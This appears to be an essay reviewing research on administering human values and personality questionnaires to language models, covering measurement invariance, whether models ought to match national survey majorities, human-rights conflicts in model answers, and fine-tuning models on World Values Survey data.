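Those who preferred the model's chart gave reasons to distrust their own answers. One had misread items about leadership. Another thought she had kept to the middle of the scale because she is Korean, and said she would give stronger opinions if she answered again. But one participant who preferred her own chart pointed out that the bot had seen only small parts of her.

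After choosing, participants read the model's reasons for its ratings. One man had given a 5 to the portrait of someone who wants their country to be secure and stable. The model gave it a 2 because he had never mentioned the subject, and when he read this, he began to agree with the model. Yun and colleagues suspect that he gave up his own view because the explanation was fluent. They are probably right, since someone can care about national security without discussing it with a chatbot.

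The man's original answer of 5 is still the right target for a model meant to predict his answers. But both that answer and his later change of mind are only fallible evidence of what he values.

### A reference point for the model's own values

People's answers can't show that a model has described its own values incorrectly. If a model rates creativity above tradition, data from Sweden are no evidence that it is mistaken. The relevant evidence would be its behaviour, which questionnaire answers predict only weakly. Human data can, however, help us interpret the size of a model's scores. A centred score of −1.7 for dominance is hard to interpret without knowing that the median for Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 cultural groups is −1.40.

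Even this comparison assumes that the questionnaire works the same way for people and models. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare giving a human test to a model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. They argue that researchers should first test for measurement invariance between people and models, as survey researchers do between countries. If invariance does not hold, either the test is faulty for one of them or the trait differs between them, if models have it at all.

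Similar averages are no substitute for this test, because a model can match human averages without responding to the content of the items. For example, a personality questionnaire might measure extraversion with two items, "is talkative" and "is quiet", answered from 1 to 5. Researchers reverse the second, so that an answer of 4 counts as 2. A model that answers 4 to everything then scores (4 + 2) / 2 = 3. In one large human sample, average scores on five personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's score falls within the human range. The PVQ has no reversed items, but centring has a similar effect, because it turns identical ratings into scores of 0, which is close to the human median for several values.

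Researchers have mostly tested invariance on personality questionnaires, with poor results. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which three models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, which shifted scores by up to 1.5 points. The human factor structure did not fit their answers, even where Cronbach's alpha was acceptable. The paper also cites work in which models shifted their answers towards the socially desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they answered more items. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* concludes that the same instrument does not measure the same property in people and models.

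*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents, found more mixed results. On questions about work performance, the models' answers had the same structure as people's. On a 17-item questionnaire about engagement at work, the average match between the models' factors and the human ones was 0.86, where 1 is perfect and a questionnaire of this shape gives about 0.76 by chance. For ten models, the match was no better than chance could produce. Models also tended to answer consistently across subscales that people treat differently, much as Libovický found with the World Values Survey.

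For the PVQ, the nearest equivalent is Rozen and colleagues' test of the value circle. All their models passed it only when the prompt named a value. Matching the human circle is also a weaker condition than having equal loadings and intercepts, so it would not by itself justify comparing a model's score for power with a human average.

A full test would need a sample of model respondents, and it isn't clear what counts as one respondent. Runs of one model differ only because of random sampling. Personas differ in ways the researcher has described, so they may reproduce human patterns that the model doesn't show when it answers without a persona. Treating each model as one respondent seems the most natural choice, but Sühr and colleagues point out that many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard derive from a few originals, so their answers are far from independent.

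*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 language models and found one dominant dimension in the differences between their answers. Questionnaires that separate many traits in people may therefore mostly measure a single difference between models.

Human groups often fail invariance tests too, and researchers still compare them. But people everywhere have bodies, families and neighbours, so a portrait of someone who wants to be safe describes a concern they recognise, even if it differs somewhat between groups. We can't assume that the portrait describes any concern a model has. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) uses the term "measurement phantoms" for regularities in language that researchers mistake for psychological traits. Pellert and colleagues recovered much of Schwartz's circle from the wording of the PVQ items alone, so the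 PVQ is vulnerable to this mistake.

### Useful scores without a shared construct

A developer can accept all of this and still find the scores useful. Suppose a company gives the PVQ in the same way to every new version of its model, and one version rates the power portraits two points higher than earlier versions did. The company would have reason to investigate, whether or not the model wants power the way a person does.

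*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls measuring human self-discipline in a model a category error, but holds that measuring a computational pattern analogous to conscientiousness "remains viable". Researchers should keep the construct's role in the theory and remove whatever presupposes a body, feelings or a life history. A PVQ portrait about wanting to be rich, for example, might become an item about acquiring more resources than a task needs.

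Sühr and colleagues discuss a related argument by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt that tests can rank models reliably without measuring a trait. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests from scratch, models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same. A questionnaire might likewise show which of two models puts more weight on tradition, even if neither score means what it would for a person. Sühr and colleagues reply that such rankings are stable only when the models share the same training data, which commercial models from different companies don't.

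A score that reliably predicted changes in a model's advice would be useful even if it didn't measure values, but that has to be shown separately, and so far the PVQ has not predicted such changes well. In Song and colleagues' experiment, instruction tuning changed PVQ ratings and the probabilities of replies in different ways. Sühr and colleagues cite another study in which models' scores on human questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality also did not track their performance on related tasks.

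Even a successful score of this kind would support only comparisons between models or between versions of one model. The claim that a model's values are closer to those of Finns than to those of Jordanians places people and models on the same scale, so it requires a construct that people and models share.

### What a model ought to value

Nearly all Egyptians say that God is very important in their lives. This implies that a model used in Egypt should say the same about itself only if we also assume that a model ought to share the majority view of the people it serves. That assumption is a moral claim, which survey data can't establish. The Egyptians did not say what a chatbot should profess, and a devout person might find a program that claims to love God absurd or offensive. Asking people what they want from models would be more relevant, and Wightman and colleagues mention a 2026 survey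 that asked about people's expectations of AI's values.

Treating human answers as ground truth also has consequences that few people would accept. The World Values Survey asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) reports that 91% of respondents in New Zealand chose "never justified", compared with 23% in Tajikistan. A model that matched each country's answers would be more tolerant of domestic violence when talking to a Tajik user than to a New Zealander.

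Zhou and colleagues tested whether the two aims conflict in practice, using five older models. For each model, they ranked countries by how similar people's survey answers were to the model's, then correlated this ranking with country rankings on each of the five WEIRD characteristics (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Three models then judged, by majority vote, whether each of the tested models' answers violated any article of four human rights charters.

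| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with countries' level of democracy | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Answers in conflict with the Universal Declaration | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 15.6% | 14.0% |
| ASEAN declaration (South-East Asia) | 16.7% | 13.5% | 15.8% | 14.2% | 13.7% |
| Arab charter | 13.0% | 10.8% | 16.4% | 12.3% | 15.4% |
| African charter | 15.3% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 15.2% | 15.6% |

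Zhou and colleagues conclude that models less aligned with WEIRD countries, such as BLOOM and Qwen, are 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violate human rights. The table gives little support for this as a general pattern. GPT-4 did best under every charter, but GPT-3.5, which resembles WEIRD countries about as much, did almost the same as Qwen on the Universal Declaration and had more conflicts than BLOOM under all three regional charters. The sample is also very small. It covers only five models, and on a few hundred questions, the gap between GPT-4 and BLOOM on the Universal Declaration is about a dozen answers.

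The assessors, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, are a further weakness because they judged their own answers as well as one another's. They agreed with human judgements on 91% of a sample of 150 answers, but if about 14% of answers are violations, an assessor that never reported a violation would be right 86% of the time.

Some of the answers counted as violations are factual claims rather than expressions of values. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are prevented from running "fairly often", and the assessors counted this as a violation of the right to take part in government, even though reporting that an election was unfair doesn't mean endorsing it. Other answers do express the kind of values the researchers were looking for, such as Llama 3 and BLOOM agreeing that a man who can't father children is not a real man.

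A human rights charter is a better candidate for a standard than a survey average, because states adopted it to state how people should be treated. But preferring the charter to majority opinion is another moral decision, as is choosing among charters that weigh individual freedoms, collective rights and state sovereignty differently.

Developers still have a good practical reason to consult the surveys. Training gives a model some pattern of answers on contested questions whether or not anyone plans it, and without survey data that pattern would probably depend on the intuition of a small number of developers, many of whom live in the same few cities. The latest complete wave of the World Values Survey has nearly 100,000 respondents, none of them chosen by an AI company. Its questions and data are public, so outsiders can check a developer's claims about them. If a model's answers on divorce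 fall outside the range of national averages, the developer may have a good reason, but it is fair to ask for it.

This use of the surveys doesn't require models to match anyone. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, similarly argues that evaluations should describe how a model's answers are distributed and whose they resemble, without judging what the model ought to be. Her benchmark compares a model's answer probabilities with the spread of answers in each country. PaLM, an early Google model, was closest to Russia and Vietnam and furthest from the Netherlands on whether people would object to homosexual neighbours. People who disagree about homosexuality can all use this result to see whose views the model's answers resemble, but Google would still have needed a moral reason to change those answers or leave them alone.

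### Training on survey answers

Some developers may decide, for good reasons, that a model should reflect a particular culture. Training it on that culture's survey answers is an obvious method, and Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, tested how well it works. They fine-tuned three small models separately for ten cultures, mostly single countries, using World Values Survey data. They then had each version judge whether texts from all ten were offensive, and measured how well each culture's own version did:

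distinctiveness = (1 / *n*) Σᵢ (*M*ᵢᵢ / maxⱼ *M*ⱼᵢ)

Here *M*ⱼᵢ is the F1 score of the version trained on culture *j* when tested on culture *i*'s texts, and *n* is the number of cultures. A score of 1 means that, on each culture's texts, no version did better than the one trained on that culture. The researchers also added Wikipedia articles about each culture and NormAd, a collection of everyday situations with local norms.

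| Model | Survey only | With Wikipedia | With NormAd | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that training on the World Values Survey alone tends to make models represent cultures as more alike, and that adding descriptions of norms keeps the cultures distinct. Adding such descriptions from NormAd raised the score for all three models, though only slightly for Gemma and Qwen. Adding Wikipedia as well removed the benefit.

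However, the measure can't show whether training made a model's ten cultural versions more alike. If they were identical, they would tie on every test and the model would score a perfect 1. Qwen's 0.92 could therefore mean that its versions were well adapted to their own cultures or that they hardly differed. Llama's lower score is easier to interpret. On average, the version trained on a culture's survey answers reached only 76% of the best version's F1 on that culture's texts, so those answers were a poor guide to what people there find offensive.

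Survey training also affected abilities that should have nothing to do with culture. Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 45.4 to 42.8, and the share of invalid replies in the offensiveness task fell from 21.2% to 10.8%. Adilazuarda and colleagues suggest that the training partly taught models to follow instructions, so a better score afterwards doesn't necessarily show cultural understanding. To make a model recognise what Koreans find insulting, a developer would probably do better to train it on Koreans' judgements of insults than on their answers about God and trust.
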